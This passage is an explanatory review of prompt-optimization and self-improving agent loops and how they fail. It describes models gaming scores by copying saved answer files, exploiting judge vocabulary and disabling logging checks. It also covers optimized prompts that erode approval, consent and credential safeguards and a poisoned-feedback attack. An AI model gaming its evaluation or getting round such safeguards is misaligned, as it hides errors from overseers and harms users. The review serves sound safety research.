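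A smaller d also doesn't prove that one system is safer than another. In Wahi's counterexample, a model has three possible outputs, each with probability 1/3. All three are worthless, but the second wrongly receives full marks. One method changes the probabilities to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and another changes them to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27). The first has a much larger d (0.280 against 0.013), but its gap falls because the wrongly scored output becomes less likely. The second raises the gap from 0.33 to 0.40. The size of d limits how much the gap can grow, but whether it grows depends on which outputs become more likely.

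A second illustration has five possible outputs and two faulty scores.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.31. Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Under this score, a simplified model of weight training raises quality to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimization pressure increases. Best-of-n sampling reaches 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 because with enough samples it nearly always returns e. The simplified model of prompting ends higher, at 0.60, because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on e.

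Score B overrates output a, which is worthless. All three methods now lower true quality. The limited prompt ends with a score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04, because output a is already common and a small change is enough to exploit the scoring error.

These calculations use chosen numbers, and a real prompt does not shift probabilities along a neat curve. Still, they refute the general claim that prompt optimization is safer because it changes less. If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its largest possible gap is at least as large. Weight training may be able to produce every behaviour that prompting can, but that would not determine which method will find a fault first.

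### Does the loop have aims of its own?

The loop can raise scores even if no model in it has the goal of raising them. EvoPrompt's optimizer model never receives the scores. The program compares them and discards the weaker prompts, which is enough to make the surviving ones improve. OPRO's meta-prompt does contain a request for a high-scoring instruction, but a model can follow it like any other instruction, without having a lasting goal.

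Selection can also work when most of the proposals are bad. In Hu and Tang's earlier runs, only 4% to 39% of the instructions proposed after the first rewrite were better than the current one. The first rewrite itself usually brought a real improvement on TREC, and in later runs with Qwen3.5-4B it accounted for about all of the final gain. That initial gain comes from the optimizer model's existing knowledge of how to write instructions.

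The optimizer model also determines which candidate prompts are available to select from. In OPRO's GSM8K runs, the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L wrote the short "Take a deep breath" sentence, while GPT-4's best instruction began "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking". The task, executor model and score were the same, so the difference in style came from the optimizer. When prompts score equally well, the optimizer's stylistic habits determine the final wording.

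In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) ran the loop without an outside score. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each started with an empty system prompt. They could rewrite it, test it in conversations with a copy running the new prompt, save it, and declare that they had finished. One set of instructions gave them no goal, another asked for a happier version of the model, and a third asked for a "better" version without defining the word. Each model had three runs under each set of instructions, 54 in all, normally with a limit of 20 rounds.

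| Model | Runs it ended itself, out of 9 | Drafts it rejected | What it tended to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | Short prompts about honesty and uncertainty |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | Short prompts about values |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | Medium-length prompts that often grew |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | Long, structured prompts, often over 1,000 words |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | Elaborate personas that it kept renaming |
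| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | New "frameworks" in place of the old ones |

Stroganov concludes that when a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. The instruction had some effect too, since models ended 15 of the 18 runs in which they were given no goal but only 7 of the 18 in which they were asked for improvement. Grok-4 ended all of its runs under the first two instructions and none under the third.

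Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it never stopped on its own. Typically, about 30% of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompts were new in each round, while the prompts stayed between 200 and 300 words long. In round 50 the model called its new prompt a "remarkable evolution", though it had kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". The loop didn't compare the prompts' results, and GPT-4o accepted new wording as an improvement.

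The models also chose their own tests, so their habits affected the measurement as well as the prompts. In the improvement runs, Claude Opus 4.5 challenged the first answer in 7 of its 9 longer test conversations, while GPT-4o did so in none of its 162. A model that asks friendly questions and accepts the replies will find little wrong with its own work.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the long run, and Stroganov found no harmful goals. This is mildly reassuring about models of that generation. But the study had only three runs per condition, and it mostly analyses what the prompts contain, which is weaker evidence than how the models behave under them. All six models had also been trained as helpful assistants, so they already had tendencies from that training when their prompts were empty.

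It is hard to tell whether these tendencies are preferences or only writing habits, since both would recur under different instructions, as these do. The distinction matters less for the finished prompt than it might seem. If an optimizer model regularly adds a sentence that doesn't affect the score, selection doesn't favor removing it. An optimizer with a real preference could get it into the prompt the same way, without lowering the score. None of these experiments shows a model doing this deliberately.

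### What follows for correcting the system

A system is correctable if people can notice its mistakes, stop it and change what it does. Optimizing for an ordinary accuracy score does nothing to protect this property.

Suppose the ticket company's prompt includes the sentence "If you are unsure, leave the ticket for a person." The sorter leaves 10 of 100 test tickets, and the scoring program counts each of them as wrong. Without the sentence, the sorter would guess on those tickets and get 6 right, raising the score by 6 points, so the loop deletes the sentence. The deletion may be only a response to unanswered tickets counting as failures, and doesn't require the optimizer model to be biased against human oversight. If the test set contained no doubtful tickets, the sentence wouldn't affect the score, and whether it survived would depend on chance or the optimizer model's editing habits.

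The company can add cases in which leaving the ticket is the right answer, so that dropping the sentence can lower a prompt's score. But the score is an average, so gains on other cases can outweigh failures on these. If 5 of 100 cases test the rule, a prompt that fails all five still beats one that passes them if it gets six more of the other cases right. A separate test that every candidate must pass prevents this trade-off, though it also covers only the situations that somebody thought to test.

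The loop is usually easy to correct. An operator can stop it, restore an older prompt or change the score, and the next run will optimize for the new score as readily as it did for the old one. This works because the scoring program, the saved versions and the stop command lie outside the text that the optimizer model edits. If a system also lets the model edit those parts, the operator can no longer be sure of being able to correct the loop.

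## How do these loops game their scoring?

A prompt-optimization loop games its scoring when it keeps a prompt that scores higher only because of a fault in the measurement. The fault may be in the software around the models, in the judge, in the labels, or in the files that the executor model can open.

The most detailed examples come from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on several months of running such loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. It lists eleven ways in which the scoring failed. The examples are specific and plausible, but the evidence is limited. The report has only one author and appears not to have been independently replicated. The systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun them. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and all the models came from one family. Every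 pass rate comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case.

### A broken prompt with a better score

One of Wahi's loops optimized the prompt of a code reviewer. The executor model rated collections of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and the loop compared its ratings with reference ratings based on expert reviews. The score was the average difference between the two, so lower was better. In an early version, the loop went wrong as follows:

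1. The optimizer model replaced the whole rubric, the rules for rating, with a placeholder.
2. With no rules to follow, the executor model wrote loose prose that lacked the expected rating fields.
3. The program that read the ratings found none. It raised no alarm and entered a 3 for every quality.
4. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original reviewer's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average difference fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
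5. The selection step made the broken prompt the winner.

A program that gives every repository the same rating can have a lower average error than a model that ranks them correctly. Suppose experts rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The model ranks them correctly, but each rating is off by 1. A program that always answers 3 is off by only 0.5 on average, although it cannot tell good code from bad.

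The optimizer model wrote a useless edit that left the executor model with nothing to work with, and the harness counted the missing answers as good ones, so neither model gamed the score. In Wahi's main account, a human audit caught the broken prompt after it was promoted, but a table in the same report contradicts this by counting the incident among the edits that automatic checks rejected.

Faults in the scoring harness can also cause a loop to reject a good prompt. In another case, the agent followed an edited prompt and returned a list of findings instead of the single record that the scoring program expected. The findings were correct, but the program crashed on the list, which could result in a score of 0%.

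A third fault was in how the harness compared quotations. The agent had to quote the offending part of a contract. The harness then took the number of words that the agent's and the reviewer's quotations shared and divided it by the number of words that appeared in either. Anything below 50% failed. If a reviewer marks 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 45% and the agent fails. A prompt that told the agent to quote more of the surrounding text would raise the score without helping the agent find more violations.

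### A judge with favourite words

The compliance suites also used a judge to compare the agent's explanation of each violation with a reviewer's. The judge was supposed to compare meaning, but it gave great weight to certain standard terms. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, but gave different, equally valid reasons. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

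The optimizer model exploited this preference by rewriting the task prompt so that the executor model opened every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at identifying defects.

Some of that rise may have been deserved. The judge had been failing correct explanations for lack of a phrase, so the preamble probably helped some answers that should have passed already. Wahi doesn't separate these from answers that should have failed but passed because of the preamble. Either way, the new pass rate doesn't show whether the agent found more violations.

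Judges can also err consistently in one direction, and a loop can exploit that error. Wahi's code reviewer gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. If this model had been the judge in a loop that improved a code-writing prompt, an instruction to discard errors silently could have raised the score.

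An optimizer can improve its score under one judge without exploiting that judge's particular preferences. The Prompt Duel Optimizer used Llama 3.3 both to guide its search and to score the results, so its advantage over a rival optimizer, SPO, might have come from matching that model's preferences. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tests this by taking ten prompts from each method and having judges from other model families grade the same saved outputs. The Prompt Duel Optimizer stayed ahead under every judge, so a preference peculiar to Llama 3.3 can't explain its lead, though a preference shared by all the judges still could.

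### Correct rules deleted to match wrong labels

Wahi's contract labels were based on human reviewers' feedback, but the program that converted the feedback into labels introduced errors. It labelled a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer model then treated the false alarm as an error to correct and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the task prompt. With the new prompt, the agent's answers matched the labels more closely, even though it did the task worse.

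No model gamed the scoring here either. The optimizer model received a correct answer marked as wrong and made an edit that would have been right if the label had been right. In a single evaluation, the error would have produced one wrong mark, but in the loop it led to an edit that affected every later contract.

### An answer key within reach

In Wahi's early runs, the executor model was an agent that could open files, and its workspace still held results from earlier evaluations. When a task seemed ambiguous, the agent listed the files in its directory, opened the saved results, and copied the expected answer for the current case word for word. One agent's recorded reasoning includes "We will output this exact string."

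Wahi compared these runs with clean ones, after deleting the saved results and removing the agent's access to files. The table gives the percentages as numbers of cases.

| Suite | With saved answers | Clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 of 47 | 32 of 47 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
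| Template completeness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Co-employment risk | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |

The agents' perfect score on contract analysis revealed that they were gaming the scoring. That suite mistakenly included a case whose expected answer was to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The agents gave that answer, although no honest reading of the contract leads to it.

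The executor model gamed the scoring in these runs without any help from an optimized prompt. But the gap between the two columns may overstate how much it gained from the saved answers, because the clean runs removed its tools as well. Wahi mentions four cases in which a tool-free agent ran out of time because its prompt told it to read a file first. All four passed with a better instruction to skip that step.

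A leak like this makes a loop useless even if nobody tries to exploit it. When every candidate scores 100%, the scores cannot show which prompt is better. If only some candidates lead the agent to the saved results, those candidates win. Wahi's optimizer model proposed instructions telling the agent to read files or run commands three times, though the report doesn't establish that the aim was to find the answers.

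### Answers copied into the prompt

An optimizer model that reads training cases can copy their answers into the task prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to optimize two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report with a wrong answer scored 0, while one with a right answer earned points if its citations led to real, relevant pages that supported its claims. The training, validation and test questions had no topics in common.

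The winning prompts scored 0.202 higher than the originals on the 24 validation questions and 0.079 higher on 500 test questions. They contained long sections, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", that paired training questions with their answers and sources. These sections made up 52% of one prompt and 39% of the other. The first such section appeared in the first edit that GEPA accepted.

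Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated validation score to luck in selecting from a small sample with a noisy judge. The evidence is against the more obvious explanation, that the agent was looking up answers. On the 24 training questions whose answers the optimizer model had seen, the new prompts scored 0.090 higher than the old ones, about the same gain as on unfamiliar topics. The share of correct answers stayed at 92%, so the answer key had little room to help, and several of its entries did not match the official answers.

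The gain of 0.090 is not conclusive by itself. If results on those 24 questions varied as much as they did on the test questions, the 95% range runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes the validation gain. The unchanged share of correct answers is better evidence, as is the study's design, because answers about the training topics could hardly help with validation questions about other topics.

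The answer key probably survived because the edits that added it also added useful rules, such as one claim per citation, and the score did not penalize the key's length enough to remove it. GEPA's meta-prompt also encourages copying answers from the cases, because it instructs the optimizer model to collect niche facts from them. If a loop ranks prompts by their results on the training cases, as OPRO does by default, a copied answer could raise the score directly.

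*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes similar growth in case-specific text on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GEPA expanded a 5-line prompt to 103 lines in the first phase and 195 in the second, mostly by adding named lessons about individual tasks. The prompt appeared to hardcode details from the first tasks, and its gains on them did not carry over to other tasks, where it made results worse.

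*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examined whether a prompt could reproduce the effects of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it as it runs. The researchers used GEPA to search for prompts whose outputs matched a steered model's. GEPA typically produced a prompt that showed the model part of the target response and told it to repeat that part. In the paper's printed example, the task was a request that the model normally refuses. The prompt quoted the opening of the target response and ordered the model to begin with it, but the model still refused.

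The optimizer model tried to produce a matching text by copying. This shortcut failed, as did the answer key in Lumer and colleagues' study. Even if it had worked, it would not have shown whether an ordinary instruction could produce the behaviour. These were preliminary runs, and Mishra and colleagues do not report how many ended this way.

### What a judge's comments teach

Methods such as GEPA pass the evaluator's comments to the optimizer model. A comment on why an answer failed describes the fault, but it also reveals what the evaluator rewards. Suppose a judge at the ticket company writes that a reply "does not acknowledge the customer's frustration". The optimizer model might tell the executor to pay attention to what upset the customer, or to begin every reply with "I understand how frustrating this is." If the judge accepts both kinds of reply, the scoring does not favor the first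 instruction.

Wahi found a risk of gaming in the safeguards meant to prevent it. A second model reviewed each proposed edit and could send it back with objections up to three times, and the optimizer model kept those objections in its context. An edit accepted on the third attempt may therefore be better, or it may just be better suited to that reviewer.

A loop can find a judge's preferences without comments from the judge, because a prompt that happens to use the right words will score higher and be kept. Comments should make this faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code, offers some support. Its developers hid the functions that checked for one kind of error, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports more frequent gaming when the agent could read them.

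Lumer and colleagues ran the only controlled comparison of this kind on prompts, and their results suggest the opposite. They varied what the scoring program gave the optimizer model, then graded all the resulting prompts the same way on 120 questions about new topics.

| Feedback during optimization | Gain on validation questions | Gain on new topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on each aspect of the citations | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
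| The same comments, with only three score levels | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| The same comments, with every output scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| A single overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Lumer and colleagues call the last column the gaming gap. The gap was larger when the optimizer model received only a number than when it received full comments, and the prompts it wrote from the number alone did worse than the original prompt on new topics. The model evidently learned useful things about the task from the comments, such as to check that a cited page supports the claim.

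The gaps do not establish that comments protect against gaming, because each row averages only two runs, the results of paired runs differed by 0.018 to 0.079, and the gap includes lucky selection as well as gaming. The table shows that withholding comments can do more harm than good, at least when they describe checkable faults such as a dead link. This may not hold for comments on matters of taste, which Lumer and colleagues did not test.

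### Gaming within a single conversation

Researchers had already described the same behaviour in models that revise their answers during use. Wahi compares the vocabulary case with two papers from 2024. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, showed that feedback on a model's outputs can lead it to game its objective. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Jane Pan, He and colleagues, found that a model which repeatedly revises its work for an evaluator can start to exploit that evaluator unprompted. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports that in such loops the evaluator's score typically keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls.

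This is called in-context reward hacking because feedback in the model's context drives the change while its weights stay the same. Later work has found it in newer models. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) gave models instructions with a planted loophole in creative writing and agentic coding tasks. The models initially exploited the loophole 50% to 70% of the time. When a model criticized its own answer and then rewrote the faulty instructions, this rate usually fell by over 90%. Because the loopholes were planted, these results don't measure how often models game ordinary instructions.

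*COBALT* (2026) covers a more naturally occurring fault, incorrect tests. Models wrote code, received results from partly incorrect tests, and revised the code, but could not change the tests. Even the latest models often followed the wrong tests, and training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These models resemble Wahi's optimizer model with the inverted tax label, because both change correct work to fit incorrect feedback.

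### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit its own code can also game a score by changing what the evaluator can measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in an experiment on false claims about tool use, where an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. The checking program relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever it used a tool. One version of the agent stopped logging the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The checker could no longer detect false claims, so this version scored highly without solving the problem. The agent was both the optimizer and the executor, and it disabled the check by changing its own code rather than the checking program. Another version made real progress by improving its logs.

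*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for such changes in published records from five systems. It counts an edit as tampering if it breaks a requirement for how the system runs, scores, records, selects or passes on its versions. For example, code that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0 would count. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as the auditor, reported at least one finding in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% for the hyperagents. Across all five systems, the rate ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%.

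These rates probably overstate gaming. In tests with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A round usually contains several edits. If it contains ten and false alarms are independent, the auditor would report tampering in about 48% of rounds with only harmless edits. The real figure may be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were in the same places as the harmful ones and had the same apparent purpose. The definition also doesn't require that an edit raise the score, so it includes careless record-keeping.

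More worryingly, the final best agents still contained an average of 5.2 findings in the hyperagent runs and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine runs. Some dated from the first ten rounds and had survived for dozens more. Selection evidently does not remove such edits by itself, though many may be harmless.

Selecting agents by score can also reduce gaming. Srikanth and colleagues tested their research agents on 38 tasks that involved writing fast programs for graphics processors, a kind of task that had not been used to select the agents. The starting agent gamed 55% of the tasks, the version from step 47 gamed 39%, and the version from step 85 gamed 32%. The human-built agent gamed 39%. The drop from 55% to 32% is encouraging, but it is a difference of about nine tasks, so the estimate is imprecise. They had deliberately separated the score an agent could see while working from the grade that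 decided whether to keep it, so an agent that fooled the first did not automatically do well on the second.

### How common is gaming?

The evidence on how often prompt optimization loops game their scoring is mostly anecdotal. Wahi's report counts 13 edits that were rejected or reversed in about fifty rounds. Six of these made performance worse, and only two, the placeholder and the saved answers, clearly involved a false gain. The count leaves out the vocabulary case, which an automatic check was unlikely to catch because it improved the score. Wahi warns that the report cannot show how often each failure occurs. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi treats the vocabulary and tax cases as evidence of exploitation and lost ability, not as a controlled estimate of how quality changes during optimization.

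Lumer and colleagues come closest to a controlled measurement of this gaming. All three of their main runs produced real gains on new topics, averaging 0.107, but the gains on validation questions were larger every time. They studied only one agent, however, and most of the extra validation gain seems to come from selecting versions that scored well by luck.

Better figures exist for loops that optimize program code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which agents repeatedly revised code to raise a proxy score, and researchers then checked the result with a more realistic test. The proxy score rose without a real improvement in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, a set of graphics-processor tasks, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithms. Those figures may include overfitting as well as deliberate exploits, and they cannot simply be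 applied to prompts, because code gives an optimizer many more ways to affect a measurement. Researchers could use the same design for prompts by running a loop many times on ordinary tasks, grading each winning prompt with an independent evaluation, and counting how many gains disappear.

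## What happens to safety rules that the score does not measure?

Many task prompts contain rules about privacy, refusals or human approval as well as instructions for the task. When the score counts only completed tasks, selection does not protect these rules. The optimizer model may delete a rule, outweigh it with longer or more emphatic text, or leave it in place and add an instruction that contradicts it. In the few experiments that let real optimizers work freely, deletion was rare, and most problems came from new instructions that conflicted with old rules.

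### One prompt, three losses

Suppose the ticket company also uses a model to answer billing tickets, with this invented prompt:

> Answer the customer's billing question. Do not reveal details of another customer's account. Ask a member of staff before you issue a refund. If a member of staff tells you to stop, stop work on the ticket.

The score is the share of tickets that the model closes with one reply. After several rounds, the best-scoring prompt reads:

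> Solve the customer's problem completely in your first reply. Compare the disputed charge with the invoice and refund duplicate charges immediately. Ask a member of staff before you issue a refund. If a member of staff tells you to stop, stop work on the ticket. Finishing the ticket is your MOST IMPORTANT job. Fast, complete answers keep customers, and every open ticket costs the company money.

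The privacy rule is gone. The approval rule is still there word for word, but it conflicts with the order to refund duplicate charges immediately. Nothing contradicts the rule about stopping, but the emphatic sentences after it may lead the model to give it less weight. Checking for missing sentences would reveal only the first of these problems.

### Rules that stay in the prompt

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with a score that counted only correct answers. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance. For two question-answering benchmarks, the starting prompt also required the model to keep answers short, reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain the answer, and output only JSON, a data format that programs can read. On HotpotQA, it required citations as well. The optimized prompt still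 contained the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases.

The optimized prompts still changed the model's behaviour. On HotpotQA, they often led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write its reasoning before the JSON. With a limit of 200 tokens per reply, 14% to 47% of replies were cut off before the answer, and Han and Kim's program counted each of these as breaking the other rules too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, most of the apparent damage disappeared, and the model declined 88% to 90% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 89% under the original prompt. But it still put reasoning first in 26% to 62% of replies, up from 3%, although the prompt told it to output only JSON.

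The result for unanswerable questions is reassuring because the optimizers had used only answerable ones, so the score did not reward keeping that rule. However, none of these requirements is a safety rule, and Han and Kim tested only one executor model.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports a similar conflict involving a safety rule. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out tasks for a user. The agent's notes contain logins, and in some tasks the login for the app it needs belongs to somebody else. Four written safeguards, such as labelling each login with its owner, are meant to prevent misuse. The researchers ran GEPA three times on these instructions, with task success as the only score.

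All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but two also turned the template for the notes into an instruction: "Use these exact credentials to authenticate to {app} as {owner} whenever needed." DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the executor model during optimization, still didn't misuse any logins. When So and colleagues gave the same two versions to the weaker Qwen3-30B, it misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 under the original instructions. The numbers are small, and So and colleagues treat the runs as a case study, but the results suggest that one model may follow the old rule while another follows the new instruction that conflicts with it.

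### Deletions that nobody notices

So and colleagues tested deletion directly by having a program remove one of the four safeguards at random in each round. The program then ran the old and new versions on the same 40 tasks, about four of which contained the trap. One selection rule kept the new version whenever it solved more tasks. It accepted 48% of the deletions, but much of this was luck, since it would also have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing. Five of its six runs ended with too few safeguards to prevent misuse. A stricter rule, which required a statistically significant improvement, accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of its six runs ended with too few safeguards.

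The tests gave little warning because the safeguards overlapped. With DeepSeek, either of two rules alone prevented nearly all misuse, so deleting one made almost no difference while the other remained, which So and colleagues call a "masked" deletion. In one run, the selection step accepted three deletions in a row even though it also checked for misuse on every trap task. The final prompt led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. A company that moved such a prompt to a cheaper model could lose protection that had seemed intact.

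Because the deletions were planted, these figures do not show how often an optimizer would propose them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that a self-editing agent may remove safety restrictions from the instructions and code around its model. When So and colleagues asked a model to make the instructions cheaper to follow, however, it rarely deleted a safeguard and more often relaxed the check inside it. Tested alone, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals. Han and Kim's search for key phrases would probably have missed changes like these.

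### Refusals before and after self-optimization

Several studies measure safety before and after an agent improves itself, but most of them change something other than the task prompt. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. The study covered agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of model calls).

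The memory experiment is the closest to prompt optimization, because the weights stayed fixed and the agent added its own text before later tasks. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software and wrote down strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its context. For the workflow experiment, they used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of model calls, to optimize a workflow for ordinary coding problems.

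| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful successes before | Harmful successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed one. When a request was malicious, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful, so the workflow was less safe than it looked.

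The memory result is the best evidence here that added text can weaken a safety behaviour, though that behaviour was a trained habit of refusing, not a written rule. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references only, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which suggests that it had been giving the strategies in its memory too much authority. But the main comparison was between having strategies and having none, so it cannot show how much of the drop in refusals came from the strategies' content and how much from the extra length. A control with equally long but irrelevant text would separate the two.

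Other work supports the same conclusion. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model stays fixed while the agent gathers experience on ordinary web tasks or harmless household tasks. The agent then receives harmful requests. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), experience from harmless tasks alone made later attacks more successful in both settings.

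### Do instructions to stop or ask for approval survive?

No study found so far has tested whether an instruction to stop when told, or to accept correction, survives prompt optimization. Such a test would be the most direct way to examine shutdownability (whether people can still stop the system). The closest studies are about approval and consent.

The second environment from So and colleagues simulates an operations service where an agent clears out-of-date entries. In some tickets, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One safeguard tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything. When the agent had only three steps per ticket, following all four safeguards left DeepSeek with too few steps, and it completed 30% of ordinary tickets. It completed all of them without any safeguards. The strict selection rule, which had protected the credential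 safeguards, let the optimizer delete the instruction to ask the owner in 15 of 20 proposals. Deleting the instruction really did improve the score, so a test for luck could not block the change.

With four steps, asking permission did not lower success. So and colleagues then made some owners not reply, which caused those tickets to fail. When this lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six runs using strict selection kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks, and all six lost it with batches of 40. Larger batches make real gains easier to detect, including a gain from no longer asking permission. They help the loop avoid edits that score well by chance, but they can also make it more likely to delete a safety rule that lowers the score.

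Removing a safety rule from the prompt does not always change what the model does. When So and colleagues removed a simulated shop assistant's instruction to confirm changes, DeepSeek still asked before making each of its 136 changes. Its default behavior protected the customer, although a new instruction to act immediately might have overridden that behavior.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines withdrawn consent in agents that run on program code. In one task, a user allows the agent to publish something and later revokes the permission. Language models repeatedly edited the agent's code to make it more efficient or clearer, under a contract that still required valid consent. One edited program saved the user's earlier permission and kept publishing after the user had withdrawn it. This is close to ignoring an instruction to stop, though the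 fault was in code, not a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues followed 72 sequences of edits on the consent tasks, using limited tests for the first three rounds and the full set from the fourth. Only 33% of the final programs were safe when the models always edited the current version, compared with 90% when they edited the original each time. With the full tests from the start, every final program was correct, and the average running cost across all the tasks was still more than 43% lower, excluding the cost of testing.

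In 14 cases, the program in use and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left unsafe code running in all 14, even though the tests had detected the fault, while restoring the original program made the agent safe each time. A prompt loop that keeps the current prompt whenever no revision is better could likewise leave an unsafe prompt in use.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) study personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. The failures they look for include weakened authorization and confirmation. They found failures with all three models and all three kinds of change, while matching agents that could not rewrite themselves stayed safe. The researchers deliberately searched for tasks where the self-editing agent failed and the other did not, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

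A direct test would start with a prompt that tells the executor model to stop on request, optimize that prompt for task success alone, and then interrupt the model during new tasks. It would also need a comparison with no stop instruction, because the model might stop when asked even without one, which would hide the loss of the rule.

### When safety is part of the score

GEPA's 11-point gain on the privacy benchmark PUPA with Qwen3 8B suggests that a loop can improve a safety property when the score includes it. But PUPA's score also counts answer quality, so the gain does not show how much less private information the system revealed.

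Optimizing for a score can also improve safety without anyone intending it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used TextGrad to optimize the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4.1 wrote the new prompts and answered the requests. All the training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a separate model scored the answers for helpfulness. On 300 other HarmBench requests, the attack success rate (the share that produced a harmful answer) started at 7% and never rose above 5% after optimization began. After the first training batch, GPT-4.1 had added instructions to put safety first.

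When Zhao and colleagues scored correctness instead of helpfulness, the attack success rate rose from 8% to as much as 27%. They suggest that the helpfulness score had also been rewarding harmlessness. A company that replaced a general helpfulness score with a narrower correctness score could therefore lose protection it did not know it had.

### Poisoned feedback

Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks on the optimization process. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or the optimizer's program. An attacker with access to queries can only add requests to the training cases, as a customer might if a company optimizes its prompt on real conversations. An attacker with access to feedback can change the score, for instance by taking over an outside service that supplies it.

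In the strongest version of the feedback attack, the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with a measure of how harmful each answer was, but still instructed the optimizer model to improve helpfulness. The optimizer wrote prompts that told the executor model to ignore its safety rules. The attack success rate rose from 7% to 54%, an increase of 48 percentage points before rounding. With a different optimizer, Trace, it rose by 45 points.

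The fake-reward attack needs access only to queries. The attacker adds text that looks like a score to each query, with high numbers for queries likely to produce harmful answers and low numbers for the rest. The optimizer model receives the queries and the real scores together, so it can treat the attacker's numbers as genuine feedback.

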